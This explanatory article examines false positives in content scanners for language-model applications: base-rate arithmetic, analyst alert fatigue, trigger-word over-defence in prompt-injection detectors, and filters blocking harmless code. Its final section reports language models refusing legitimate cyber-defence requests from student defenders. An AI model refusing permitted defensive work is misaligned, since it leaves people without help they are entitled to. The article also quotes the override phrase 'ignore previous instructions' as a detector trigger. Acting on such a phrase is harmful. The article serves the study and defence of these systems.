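# False positives and alert fatigue in content scanners for language-model applications

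## What content scanners do and why most of their alerts can be false

A content scanner is software that reads the text passing through an application built on a large language model and flags anything that appears to break a policy. The policy may cover requests for dangerous instructions, leaks of personal data, or prompt injection, which is text written to make the model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's. Companies use scanners on chatbots, coding assistants and agents (systems in which the model calls tools such as mail clients or databases on a user's behalf). Some scanners block the text they flag, while others let it through and alert a person, usually a security analyst, who has to decide whether anything is wrong.

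Most of a scanner's alerts can be false even when it makes few mistakes. Harmless messages usually outnumber harmful ones by so much that wrongly flagging a small fraction of them produces more alerts than all the harmful messages do. This effect is well known from older alarm systems in computer security, and it also applies to scanners for language models.

### Where scanners sit and how they judge

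An application can check text when the user's input arrives, when it fetches outside content such as a web page or an email, and when the model has written its response. Min, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *HE-Guardrail*, a study of scanners that run on encrypted text, point out that an input scanner can reject a request before the operator pays for an answer, but can check only the input. A response scanner checks what the model wrote, so it can catch a harmful answer to an innocent-looking question, but it adds delay because it has to wait for the model to finish. Other scanners use the model's internal signals during the computation, so only an operator with access to the model's inner workings can run them.

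Fetched content needs its own check because an attacker can plant instructions in it without ever talking to the application. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) tests detectors that look for traces of this attack after an agent's session is over. They score the record of the agent's tool calls, and an alert sends the session to an analyst for audit.

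Scanners also differ in how they reach a verdict. The simplest use patterns. A rule for US social security numbers, for instance, looks for nine digits in groups of three, two and four, and an analyst can see at once which string set it off. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of defences for language models, says such rules need little computing power and are easy to interpret, but miss attacks that match no existing pattern.

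A trained classifier learns from labelled examples and scores how likely each text is to belong to a category such as prompt injection. Wang and colleagues find that classifiers capture more complex patterns than rules do and handle new attacks better. The drawback for the analyst is that a classifier gives only a score, while a rule gives the string it matched.

The third kind is the guard model, a language model trained or instructed to judge whether other text is safe. Meta's Llama Guard, a common example, takes the text together with safety instructions and answers "safe" or "unsafe". *TWGuard* (2026), a case study of a guard model adapted to one local linguistic context, notes that such models produce a discrete verdict at a fixed threshold, whereas an ordinary classifier produces a continuous score. A guard model still assigns a numerical value to each word, and Min and colleagues implement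 Llama Guard's decision by comparing the two values and blocking when "unsafe" has the higher one. An operator needs access to those values to move the threshold.

### From a message to an alert

Suppose an employee asks an assistant to summarise an email from a supplier, and the application runs a prompt-injection classifier over the email before the model reads it. The classifier converts the text into numbers and computes a score, say 0.83. This is above the application's threshold, say 0.5, so the application flags the email and withholds it from the model. It also puts an alert in the analyst's queue and logs the time, the scanner's name and the score, but not the phrase that raised the score.

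A score of 0.83 does not mean an 83% chance of an attack. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained one classifier five times, changing only the random seed, and each time picked the threshold that worked best on a validation set. The chosen thresholds ranged from 0.010 to 0.904, while the quality of the resulting decisions hardly changed. They also found that the scores were overconfident. Better calibration would only partly help, because a calibrated score is correct only for the mix of harmful and harmless text used to calibrate it.

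The threshold is the operator's main control. Raising it reduces false flags but lets more harmful text through. Many operators will start from the default. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), a re-evaluation of prompt-injection detectors for agents, reports results at each detector's default of 0.5 but treats performance at a false-positive rate of 1% as the figure that matters. It uses this low rate because a scanner that checks every tool output processes far more benign outputs than injected ones. The study sets the 1% threshold on the same benign texts it then uses for the test, which a company can't do because it has to choose its threshold before the traffic arrives. The paper acknowledges that this method makes the detectors look better.

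### Precision and the base rate

Four quantities describe a scanner at a given threshold:

- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that the scanner flags.
- Recall is the share of harmful items that it flags.
- Precision is the share of flags that are correct.
- The base rate is the share of all traffic that is harmful.

Developers usually publish the false-positive rate and recall, which they can measure on test sets. The analyst experiences precision, the share of alerts that are correct. Precision is determined by the false-positive rate, recall and the base rate, which is the share of scanned items that contain what the scanner is looking for.

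Take N exchanges and write b for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false-positive rate. There are N × b harmful exchanges, and the scanner flags N × b × r of them. There are N × (1 − b) harmless exchanges, and the scanner flags N × (1 − b) × f of those. Precision is the number of correct flags divided by the number of all flags, and N cancels:

precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

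Abbasi and colleagues use the same formula, which assumes that recall (r) and the false-positive rate (f) do not change when the base rate (b) does. It implies that when the base rate is small, most flags are false if f exceeds roughly b × r.

If a scanner with a recall of 90% checks one million exchanges, of which 0.1% are harmful, it flags 900 of the 1,000 harmful ones. Both percentages are assumptions. The false-positive rate is one that Min and colleagues measured for Llama Guard 3-8B, a version with eight billion parameters, which rejected 33 of 1,805 benign prompts, or 1.83%. At that rate, the scanner also flags about 18,280 of the 999,000 harmless exchanges. Its precision is therefore about 4.7%, with some twenty false flags for every correct one. If the false-positive rate were 0.05%, there would be about 500 false flags and precision would rise to about 64%.

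The table varies one assumption at a time.

| Base rate | Recall | False-positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 1.83% | 900 | 18,280 | 4.7% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 0.05% | 900 | 500 | 64% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 1.83% | 1,000 | 18,280 | 5.2% |
| 0.1% | 61.3% | 1.83% | 613 | 18,280 | 3.2% |
| 1% | 90% | 1.83% | 9,000 | 18,120 | 33% |
| 0.01% | 90% | 1.83% | 90 | 18,300 | 0.5% |

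Perfect recall adds half a percentage point. The 61.3% row comes from Min and colleagues' attacks on Llama Guard, which let through an average of 38.7% across six families of attack, so the assumed 90% is generous. Llama Guard stopped 97% of the attacks in one family but 1.5% in another, where the harmful aim emerges over several turns of conversation.

The 1.83% rate also needs care because 1,000 of the benign prompts came from OR-Bench, a test set designed to provoke needless refusals. Llama Guard rejected 1.37% of the remaining 805, which were general instructions from AlpacaEval. That rate would put precision at 6.2%. Min and colleagues also computed the decisions under encryption, but these matched the ordinary decisions for 99.7% of all the prompts they tried, so encryption can have changed only a few.

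A false-positive rate near 0.05% is attainable, at a price. In the same experiment JBShield, a scanner that uses the model's internal signals, rejected one benign prompt in 1,805. It also let 77% of the attacks through. On the million exchanges it would produce about 550 false flags and 230 correct ones, a precision of 29%, and it would miss 770 harmful exchanges. (One rejected prompt is a thin basis for a rate, so the 550 is rough.)

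In computer security, the argument goes back to Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999) and its journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). The base-rate fallacy means ignoring how rare a condition is when judging what a positive test means. Axelsson first gives the example of a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the 1% of healthy people who wrongly test positive far outnumber the people who have the disease.

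He then imagined a small computer installation that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each touching ten records, so that 2 in 100,000 records are intrusive. A detector that caught every intrusion and raised a false alarm on only 1 harmless record in 100,000 would be right in 66% of its alarms. Lowering its detection rate to 70% would reduce that only to 58%. But if false alarms rose to a hundred a day, only about 2% of alarms would be right, even with perfect detection. Axelsson concluded that an intrusion detector is limited by its ability to suppress false alarms, and that the number of false alarms should be judged against the number of intrusions expected. He called his probabilities subjective and asked for measurements to replace them.

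Measurements on language-model scanners now support his argument, although researchers still choose the base rate. Shire and Kim report two fine-tuned classifiers that look excellent on a conventional test. Their precision is 89% and 81% when one message in ten is an injection, but 7.0% and 3.8% when one in a thousand is, the rate Shire and Kim regard as realistic. Conventional tests rarely show this drop. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of detectors for agents and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, and that none of the evaluations varied that share. In their own tests, one detector that ranked attacks above harmless sessions fairly well had a precision of 7.6% when 2% of sessions were attacks, and 0.4% when 0.1% were.

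They also found that a scanner's false-positive rate varies with the traffic it scans. With attacks still making up 2% of sessions, that detector's precision was 11.7% when all the harmless sessions were plainly benign and 3.9% when they were all chosen to be hard to tell from attacks. A company whose staff discuss security all day can therefore expect a larger share of false alerts than a recipe service running the same software.

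Stronger models have not solved this problem. Abbasi and colleagues ran a published guard prompt called AlignmentCheck on Claude Sonnet 5.5, a recent commercial model. At an attack rate of 2%, its implied precision was 32% on one benchmark and 5.4% on another.

### Three things called a false positive

This arithmetic assumes that someone has sorted flags into correct and false, but people in security sort them in different ways. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary entry *False Positive* gives several definitions, including a security tool's incorrect classification of benign content as malicious and an alert that wrongly indicates a vulnerability. In both cases the tool has made an error, whereas analysts often use the term for any alert that led to nothing useful. Slowik, in *Revisiting the Idea of the "False Positive"*, written while he was an engineer at the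 security company Gigamon, calls the usual understanding "arguably incorrect" and defends a rigorous definition against the charge of pedantry. Rigour matters in practice because the term is used for at least three different situations, and the fix for one can do harm in another.

One cause of false alerts is detector error, where the scanner assigns text to the wrong category. Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of an agent's tools from a detector that had learned to rely on them, as would happen if a company connected new tools. The detector's false-positive rate rose from 4.5% to 73.7% because its training had never covered such inputs. Hiding some tool names at random during training as well kept the rate between 5.3% and 7.0%, which no change to the company's policy would have done.

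Another cause is a policy that is broader than its owner needs. In *Reducing false positives in AI workflows*, a post for the software company Speakeasy, Gowda describes a rule against personal data and an internal tool that returns customer records. If the rule covers that tool, it triggers an alert whenever the tool returns a record, and each detection is accurate because the records do contain personal data. Retraining the detector to ignore customer records would make it miss them in places where they should not appear. Gowda instead recommends narrowing the rule to the user's prompts, or to the groups of staff for whom the behaviour is a concern, and testing it on past sessions before switching it on.

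Gowda goes further and claims that most false positives in AI security come from overly broad policies, not faulty detectors. The post gives no counts, and Speakeasy sells the controls that adjust scope. The error rates that Min, Shire and their co-authors measured on plainly harmless prompts show that detectors also cause many false positives. A company can find out how much each cause contributes only by checking its own log.

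The remaining case is the benign trigger, a flag that correctly matches its rule but has a legitimate explanation. Suppose a company's security team pastes a known injection text into the assistant to check that the scanner works, and the scanner flags it. The detector made no error, since the text is a real injection, and the policy isn't too broad, since the company wants to catch such texts from anyone. The event is harmless because of who sent the text and why, which the text itself doesn't show. The analyst needs a way to find this out, perhaps a calendar of planned tests or a colleague to ask, and then closes the event with a note. A standing exemption for the team's accounts would be quicker, but exemptions of the sort Gowda describes leave no violation in the log, so an intruder who took over one of those accounts would go unnoticed.

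The definition of "false" also changes the figures. With the same scanner and traffic, a team that counts benign triggers as false will report lower precision than a team that counts them as correct. In the worked example above, "false" means a flag on a harmless prompt.

### Alert fatigue and triage

Alert fatigue is the decline in attention and trust that comes from handling many alerts that need no action. The security company Rapid7, in *What is Alert Fatigue in the Security Operations Center (SOC)?*, lists its effects as delayed investigations, missed serious signals and the habit of dismissing an alert as one more false positive. Axelsson expected similar effects on the lone security officer in his imagined installation. In 2000 he knew of no experiments on this in computer security, so he relied on studies of control rooms in power stations, mills and ships. He inferred from them that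 most operators would have lost faith in a device by the time half its alarms were false. About 95% of the flags from the scanner in the example are false, which is far above that level.

Triage is the sorting of flagged events into those to act on, those to investigate and those to close. The time it takes grows with the number of flags, whether or not they are correct. If an analyst spends two minutes on each of the 19,180 flags in the example, the queue takes about 640 hours. At a false-positive rate of 0.05%, it takes about 47 hours. Two minutes may be plenty for a pattern match, because the analyst can see the matching string. A score of 0.83 on a long email is likely to take longer, because the analyst first has to work out which sentence could have produced the score.

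## What security analysts say about false alarms

Security teams were dealing with unexplained alarms long before language models had content scanners. Many organisations run a security operations centre, a team that monitors their computers and networks and investigates alarms from detection tools. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) asked people who work in these centres how they tell real alarms from false ones. They asked about network and computer alarms, but many of the answers also apply to a scanner that reports a score without a reason.

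### The study and the figure in its title

The researchers surveyed 20 practitioners online and used the answers to choose their interview questions. They then interviewed 21 practitioners in seven centres, five of which monitored other organisations' networks as a service. New themes became rare after the thirteenth interview and none appeared after the nineteenth, so they stopped recruiting. They found participants through institutional contacts, mostly in Britain, and warn against generalising from the results.

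In the survey, 14 of the 20 respondents agreed that their tools often produce false positives, and two disagreed. Twelve found the number of alerts from intrusion detection systems overwhelming, and four did not. Six agreed that these systems are inadequate at detecting attacks, but seven disagreed.

The 99% in the title of Alahmadi and colleagues' paper is an estimate by a lead analyst at a monitoring company, who said that 99% of the alarms there were false positives and added that "we still have to look at them". Nobody counted alarms to check this. Taken literally, it means a precision of 1%, not a false-positive rate of 99%. Survey respondents gave widely differing ratios. One said that 1 in 100 investigated alerts was a real threat, and another said that 50 in 200 were legitimate. Alahmadi and colleagues attribute most of the 99% to benign triggers, so they do not treat it as a measurement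 of the tools' accuracy.

### Wrong alarms and benign triggers

The interviewees distinguished a "false alarm", which has no security event behind it, from a benign trigger, which matches its rule but has a legitimate explanation. One gave the example of a rule that detects outdated versions of Java. The rule is right every time, but so many companies run old versions that it produces a large number of alarms that nobody acts on.

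In another example, a customer of one monitoring company sold a piece of furniture called a drop table (the interviewee assumed it was a fold-down side table). "Drop table" is also a database command that attackers insert into web requests to delete data, so every sale set off the alarm for that attack. The rule was poor, but the analysts felt unable to switch it off. This case is harder to classify, but it is closer to a detector error than to a benign trigger because the rule was meant to catch commands and it caught a product name.

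The distinction may explain why Kokulu and colleagues reported in 2019 that staff in these centres did not see false positives as a significant problem, contrary to what most researchers believed. An analyst who regards a benign trigger as a correct alarm can complain about the number of alarms without blaming the detector.

In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues later counted these categories among 115.6 million network alerts that an American supercomputing centre recorded between 2018 and 2022. About 49% were benign triggers, at least 27% came from attacks that failed, and 0.01% were associated with attacks that succeeded. The alerts' precision is therefore 0.01% if only successful attacks count as correct and at least 27% if failed ones count too. A company with a content scanner likewise has to decide whether to count a flag as correct when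 the model ignored the injected instruction.

These shares come from a research network that is partly open to outside users, so a company behind a strict firewall may see a different mix. A single incident can also produce many alerts, so the share of alerts is a poor guide to the share of incidents. One break-in through a misconfigured database produced 1,069 alerts of a single type. Despite the volume of alerts, 4 of the 11 successful attacks in the period could not be detected from the network alerts.

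### Closing an alarm with local knowledge

Analysts often closed alarms using facts that the alarms didn't contain. One team investigated a surge of unfamiliar network traffic before learning that colleagues had installed a new security tool without telling them. Elsewhere, an analyst investigated heavy traffic from a customer to another company, then learned that the customer had recently bought that company. Another analyst learned to check working hours after a lack of traffic on a Friday turned out to be normal for a customer in a region where people don't work that day. In the survey, 58% of respondents said they used their knowledge of regular network activity to process alerts, and 47% said they used the severity rating.

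Analysts who monitor someone else's network have the most trouble learning about it. They see the logs their contract covers, and some customers classify their network diagrams, so an analyst may never see them. One engineer said that analysts who worked for outside customers were afraid of leaving anything out and reported many alarms just to be safe. The customer then has to judge those alarms.

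A sudden run of flags from a content scanner can have an ordinary cause, such as a product team changing the assistant's system prompt that morning. The flagged text may look alarming, but an analyst can find the explanation in the team's change log.

### Five properties of a useful alarm

Alahmadi and colleagues concluded from their interviews that an alarm should be reliable, explainable, analytical, contextual and transferable. The researchers, not the analysts, drew up this list, and they did not test whether alarms with these properties lead to better decisions. They framed the list around machine-learning tools, which only two survey respondents used.

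Applying what analysts say about false alarms to language models requires a further inference. Suppose a developer asks a coding assistant to explain a known attack on her company's website so she can fix the weakness. The answer includes a sample of the attack code, and a scanner flags the answer as malicious.

To make alarms more reliable, the researchers recommend counting false alarms and benign triggers separately, building detectors for specific behaviours, and feeding analysts' verdicts back into the model. The developer's case would count as a benign trigger, since the code is real attack code. Feeding back that verdict needs care, because a detector that learns from it to pass attack code would also pass it for someone who meant to use it, as the text of the two answers could be identical.

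Three interviewees called intrusion detection systems black boxes, a complaint that underlies the call for explainable alarms. Commercial tools often gave analysts a generic alarm name and a one-sentence description without revealing the detection logic. One incident responder said he could not have much respect for an alarm "if you don't tell me the reason you fire". Another analyst said that a vague alarm left the team unsure whether an attack had happened, so they had to inspect the raw network data. A usable explanation for the flagged answer would identify the passage with the attack code and the policy it appeared to break. Alahmadi and colleagues add that explanations should help analysts recognise when to distrust the detector.

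An analytical alarm helps analysts pursue their own questions, such as whether the activity is still going on or which programs were running. If the alarm flagged a model's response, they would want to know what the developer had asked, whether she received the answer, and whether an agent ran the code. The flag therefore has to link to the whole conversation and any tool calls. The researchers concede that software is still far from reproducing this kind of reasoning, and warn that building analysts' experience into software could also build in their biases.

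Context means facts about the organisation that are attached to the alarm. In this case, they would include the developer's role, the assistant's purpose and perhaps an open repair ticket for the website. Privacy limits how much of this data a vendor should hold, and Alahmadi and colleagues expect it to stay within each client's own operations centre.

The last property, transferability, concerns the detector that raises the alarm. A vendor would train it on general data, and each organisation would adapt it to its own data. A security firm's assistant may produce attack code every day, while there is little reason for a bank's public chatbot to produce any, so one setting is unlikely to suit both.

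### Measured effects on analysts

A 2025 survey of alert-fatigue research by Tariq and co-authors in *ACM Computing Surveys* sorts the causes into four structural categories, according to a summary by the security company Vectra AI. A literature review organises existing findings and does not measure how alarms affect analysts, and few experiments have measured that effect.

Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, tested 12 analysts from one European operations centre on six cases from the centre's records. The analysts had 30 minutes and their usual tools. For each case they had to decide whether the alarm was true or false and write down why. They decided correctly in 60 of 72 instances, or 83%, but gave the actual cause in only 22.

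In one case, a scheduled security scan had set off the alarms. All 12 analysts recognised it as harmless and eight explained it correctly, helped by a database that identified the machine as a scanner. In another case, a firewall rule allowed unusual traffic from developers. Eleven analysts judged it correctly, but only one could say why. Some admitted that the traffic had just felt normal. Many complained of missing information, although nearly all of what they wanted was in the logs or the database. Analysts with more experience or confidence did not give better explanations.

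Moosmann and colleagues did not vary the number of alarms, so their results show how hard alarms are to explain but not how fatigue affects analysts. Some analysts may have understood a cause but described it badly. The evidence that some cases were harder than others is also weak, because differences as large as those between the scan and the three cases with the most wrong answers would arise by chance about 8% of the time. The paper also lists one case as a false positive but describes it as a true alarm in a footnote, which puts 12 of the 72 decisions in doubt.

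An older experiment, reported in Layman and Roden's *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023), set the share of false alarms at 50% for one group and 86% for another. According to *Cry Wolf* (2020), which describes the software for the experiment, each of the 51 participants judged 50 alarms. Each of the 25 people in the first group saw 25 true alarms, and each of the 26 in the second saw seven.

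Layman and Roden report a statistically significant difference between the groups in precision, the share of alarms participants called true that were in fact true. But precision would differ even if both groups judged equally well. Someone who recognises 80% of true alarms and wrongly confirms 20% of false ones would have a precision of 80% in the group with the smaller share of false alarms and about 39% in the other. The difference is therefore poor evidence that false alarms made people worse at the task. The median participant finished in about 15 minutes, which leaves little time for fatigue to build up.

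Roden suspected that false alarms might even help analysts. In *An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance* (Roden, Layman and colleagues, 2019), he suggested that analysts become comfortable with many false alarms, which teach them what normal activity looks like and make abnormal activity stand out. This is his opinion, based partly on personal experience.

More recent work has focused on the order in which analysts see alerts. In *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) ranked alerts by signs such as their rarity and the number of different rules that had fired on the same machine. Across eight datasets, a true alert ranked above a false one 92% of the time on average, compared with 72% when they ranked alerts by severity alone. Analysts who start at the top of such a list should find more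 attacks in the same time. But the experiment involved no analysts and assumed that every alert takes equally long to check, so Uetz and colleagues claim only that the method may reduce fatigue.

Even less research has tested analysts' trust in alerts. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) proposes a 40-participant experiment to test whether better signals of an alert's reliability improve triage, but leaves running it for future work.

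### Vendors' survey figures

The most widely circulated figures come from industry surveys. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) repeats Vectra AI's claims from 2023 that teams receive an average of 4,484 alerts a day, cannot act on 67% of them and consider 83% false. Vectra AI's *Alert fatigue explained* cites a 2025 survey by the training organisation SANS, in which 73% of security teams named false positives as their main detection problem. It also cites a 2026 report by Microsoft and the research firm Omdia that puts the share of false alerts at 46%.

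The 83% and 46% figures are too far apart to describe the same situation. The surveys did not share a definition of a false positive, so the gap could mean that alerts improved or that the surveys counted different things. Vectra AI also sells products meant to reduce the problem. Such surveys are reasonable evidence that security teams feel overloaded, but they do not show how many attacks those teams missed as a result.

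### No measurements for language-model alerts

None of these studies observed analysts handling alerts from a language-model scanner. The closest is a study by Singh and colleagues of analysts in a working operations centre who used language models to help with alerts from other systems. The models themselves were not being monitored. According to *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations*, the analysts used the models to make sense of events and gather context, and seldom for the final decision. Singh and colleagues recommended that such assistants present evidence instead of recommendations.

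The older findings may not fully apply to content scanners. A flagged response is usually easier to read than a record of network traffic, which could make triage faster. But a classifier score alone gives an analyst less information than a matched rule does. Researchers could measure which difference matters more by giving analysts real scanner flags, as Moosmann and colleagues did with network alarms.

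## Trigger words: harmless prompts that detectors flag

A prompt-injection classifier may flag a developer's harmless question about whether she can ignore a warning in her code, because many attacks tell a model to ignore its previous instructions. *PIGuard* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls such mistakes over-defence and attributes them to trigger words, which are common in attacks but also have innocent uses. These false positives are detector errors, since the policy covers injections and the question isn't one.

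The researchers built NotInject, a test set of harmless prompts that contain trigger words, and trained a classifier to make fewer mistakes on such prompts. Most of the details come from an earlier version of the paper, Li and Liu's *InjecGuard* (2024). The classifier was also called InjecGuard at first, but the team renamed it PIGuard because of licensing issues, according to the *PIGuard* page on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

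### Building NotInject

Li and Liu started with a collection of injection attacks and a collection of ordinary requests. They ranked the words in each by frequency, with the most frequent word in first place, and calculated the difference between a word's two ranks:

Δr(w) = R_b(w) − R_m(w)

R_b(w) is the rank of the word w among ordinary requests, and R_m(w) is its rank among attacks. A word that ranked 3,000th among ordinary requests and 40th among attacks would have a difference of 2,960 and be a strong candidate. A word like "the" is near the top of both lists, so its difference is small and it is excluded.

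They then asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, whether each candidate was especially frequent in attacks, and discarded the irrelevant ones. Three people with security expertise scored the remaining words from 1 (rarely found in attacks) to 5 (frequently found). Li and Liu kept the 113 words with an average score above 3.

GPT-4o-mini wrote 339 harmless prompts around these words: 113 with one trigger word, 113 with two and 113 with three. A language model checked the prompts for anything that could work as an injection, and the researchers reviewed them by hand. The set includes everyday questions, technical queries, creative tasks and prompts in languages such as Chinese and Russian. Li and Liu chose the words because they appear often in attacks, and did not select prompts that a detector had already got wrong.

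### How the detectors did

They tested five classifiers built to detect prompt injection: Fmops, Deepset, Meta's PromptGuard, ProtectAIv2 and the commercial LakeraGuard. They also had three language models judge the prompts. Every prompt in NotInject is harmless, so a detector's false-positive rate on it is 100% minus its accuracy. The table shows the share of prompts flagged and adds PIGuard for comparison. The other harmless prompts come from two general test sets, PINT and WildGuard.

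| Detector | NotInject prompts flagged | Other harmless prompts flagged | Attacks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fmops | 94.4% | 65.4% | 93.5% |
| Deepset | 94.7% | 65.9% | 91.5% |
| PromptGuard | 99.1% | 73.2% | 97.1% |
| ProtectAIv2 | 43.4% | 13.8% | 48.6% |
| LakeraGuard | 12.4% | 9.1% | 53.2% |
| GPT-4o | 13.3% | 9.2% | 79.1% |
| Llama-2-chat | 23.6% | 39.0% | 31.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.3% | 4.8% | 28.3% |
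| PIGuard | 12.7% | 14.3% | 77.4% |

ProtectAIv2, the best of the four existing open-source classifiers, was right on 56.6% of the prompts. The other three were right on fewer than 6%. Li and colleagues report in their abstract that accuracy dropped to about 60%, close to random guessing, but that figure fits only ProtectAIv2. The comparison with guessing is also loose, because the set contains no attacks, so a detector that never flags anything would get a perfect score. Llama Guard 3 came close, wrongly flagging only one of the 339 prompts, but it missed most attacks when tested on prompts that contained them.

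Trigger words can't explain all the errors of the three weakest classifiers, which also flagged about two thirds or more of the other harmless prompts. ProtectAIv2 gives better evidence of their effect, since it flagged 2.8% of the harmless prompts in PINT but 43.4% of those in NotInject. Its false positive rate also rose with the number of trigger words, from 24% with one to 52% with two and 54% with three. GPT-4o's rate rose from 4% to 14% and 21%.

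Some of this rise may come from the topics of the prompts. The subset with one trigger word has 58 everyday questions and 16 technical ones, while the subset with three has 19 everyday questions and 41 technical ones. If detectors are more likely to flag technical text, they would flag a larger share of the second subset even without the trigger words.

### Why training data produces the bias

A classifier learns whatever separates the two classes in its training data. If "ignore" appears in 200 of 1,000 training attacks and 2 of 1,000 harmless texts, 99% of the training texts containing it are attacks. The classifier can then do well by giving the word a high score and the rest of the sentence little weight. Researchers call this shortcut learning.

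The shortcut works much less well after deployment. If "ignore" appears in attacks and in harmless messages at the same rates as before, but only one message in 1,000 is an attack, a million messages will include 200 attacks with the word and about 2,000 harmless messages with it. Only 9% of the messages containing "ignore" will be attacks.

Li and Liu increased this bias in their own classifier with a small addition to its training data. The data contained few injections hidden in formats such as spreadsheets, emails and log files, so they added 435 examples, which made up less than 3% of the attacks in the final training data. The classifier then caught 76.0% of attacks, up from 70.2%, but the share of NotInject prompts it flagged rose from 24.8% to 35.7%.

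The developers of the other detectors had not published their training data, so it could not be checked. For the question about the code warning, ProtectAIv2 gave very high attention weight to the word "ignore". Attention weights show how strongly a model connects parts of a text, but a high weight isn't proof that the word caused the flag. To be sure, an analyst would need a method for locating the responsible word.

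### Retraining with harmless examples

Li and Liu's remedy, "Mitigating Over-defense for Free", has five steps:

1. Train a classifier on the collected attacks and harmless texts in the usual way.
2. Give it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word. A single token can't be an attack, so any token that the classifier labels as one points to a bias.
3. Ask GPT-4o-mini to write harmless texts that contain random combinations of one, two or three of these tokens.
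4. Have a language model check that the new texts are safe.
5. Add them to the training data as harmless examples and train a new classifier from scratch.

The researchers generated 1,000 texts, but their list of training data includes only 762, presumably because the check removed the others. A company that can't retrain its scanner can still use the second step. If it can send the scanner single words and see the results, it can give its analysts a list of the words that trigger a flag on their own.

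Retraining the classifier from scratch with the extra texts cut the share of NotInject prompts flagged from 35.7% to 12.7%, and the share of attacks caught rose slightly, from 76.0% to 77.4%. When Li and Liu instead gave the existing classifier further training on the new texts, it still flagged 31.9% of NotInject prompts. With an older method for removing shortcuts, the classifier flagged only 13.3%, but it caught only 65.5% of attacks.

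PIGuard's accuracy averaged 83.5% across NotInject, other harmless prompts and attacks, compared with 63.8% for ProtectAIv2. Li and Liu describe this gap of about 20 percentage points as a 30.8% improvement, but the figure in the published abstract is 30.4%.

Increasing the number of generated texts from 500 to 2,000 reduced the share of NotInject prompts the classifier flagged from 25.4% to 7.4%, but it also reduced the share of attacks caught from 80.6% to 71.1%. Li and Liu chose 1,000 because it gave the best average accuracy. However, they calculated that average on the same test sets they used for their main results, which makes those results look somewhat better than they would on new data.

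NotInject may also favour PIGuard because GPT-4o-mini wrote both the test prompts and the extra training texts from similar instructions. PIGuard may have learned to recognise that model's style as harmless. On difficult harmless prompts from PINT, which Li and Liu did not generate, the retraining reduced false flags only from 12.1% to 8.9%. PIGuard also flags a slightly larger share of the other harmless prompts than of NotInject, so most of its remaining errors probably have causes other than trigger words.

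### False positives in technical work

Programmers get false positives even on prompts that weren't written to contain trigger words. For Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market*, researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks sent 1,000 harmless prompts to three unnamed cloud platforms. The prompts came from collections of encyclopaedia questions, mathematics problems, Python code and image descriptions, plus some that used words like "kill" innocently. The researchers turned on every safety filter at its strictest setting and finished testing before 10 March 2025.

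| Platform | Prompts blocked by the input filter | Code review | Mathematics | Encyclopaedia questions | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (0.1%) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 (0.6%) | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 131 (13.1%) | 25 | 95 | 6 | 5 |

Code review was the only type of request that all three platforms blocked. One blocked prompt contained a Python script for drawing charts of complex data. Unit 42 suggests that certain keywords or formats in code may trigger the filters because they resemble an exploit, but it did not test this by changing the code. That explanation also doesn't cover the 95 mathematics questions that Platform 3 blocked. Unit 42 doesn't report how many prompts of each type there were, so we can't tell from the counts whether code was more likely to be blocked than mathematics.

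Out of a million harmless prompts like these, Platform 1 would block about 1,000 and Platform 3 about 131,000. These rates are for the strictest settings, and more lenient settings would presumably block fewer.

Security staff have a harder problem than other programmers because their work requires the vocabulary of attacks. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) at the data company Scale AI examined 2,390 exchanges from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. They measured refusals by the language models, not flags from a scanner. A refusal reaches the user directly and does not necessarily create an alert for an analyst.

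The models refused 291 requests, or 12.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%. All three models date from 2024, so newer ones may behave differently. The rate also varied by task:

- system hardening (making a computer's settings more secure): 43.8%
- malware analysis: 34.3%
- vulnerability assessment: 22.7%
- incident response: 18.9%
- log analysis: 0%

Campbell and colleagues treat every refusal as a mistake because all the students were defenders. But one student, who wanted to train a team, asked for a tool that would try default passwords on every web application in a network. If a scanner flagged that request, the flag would be a benign trigger.

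Campbell and colleagues also listed eleven attack-related words, including "exploit", "payload" and "shell". The models refused 30.5% of the prompts that contained one of these words and 11.2% of the rest, a ratio of 2.72. The researchers sorted the students' prompts by vocabulary and did not compare matched pairs. They describe the two groups as equivalent in meaning, but students who wrote "payload" may have been asking for riskier things.

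The listed words account for few of the refusals. The overall refusal rate of 12.2% is only slightly higher than the 11.2% rate for prompts without those words, which implies that only about 5% of the prompts, roughly 120, contained one. Those prompts led to about 37 refusals, so about seven in eight refusals were for prompts with none of the words.

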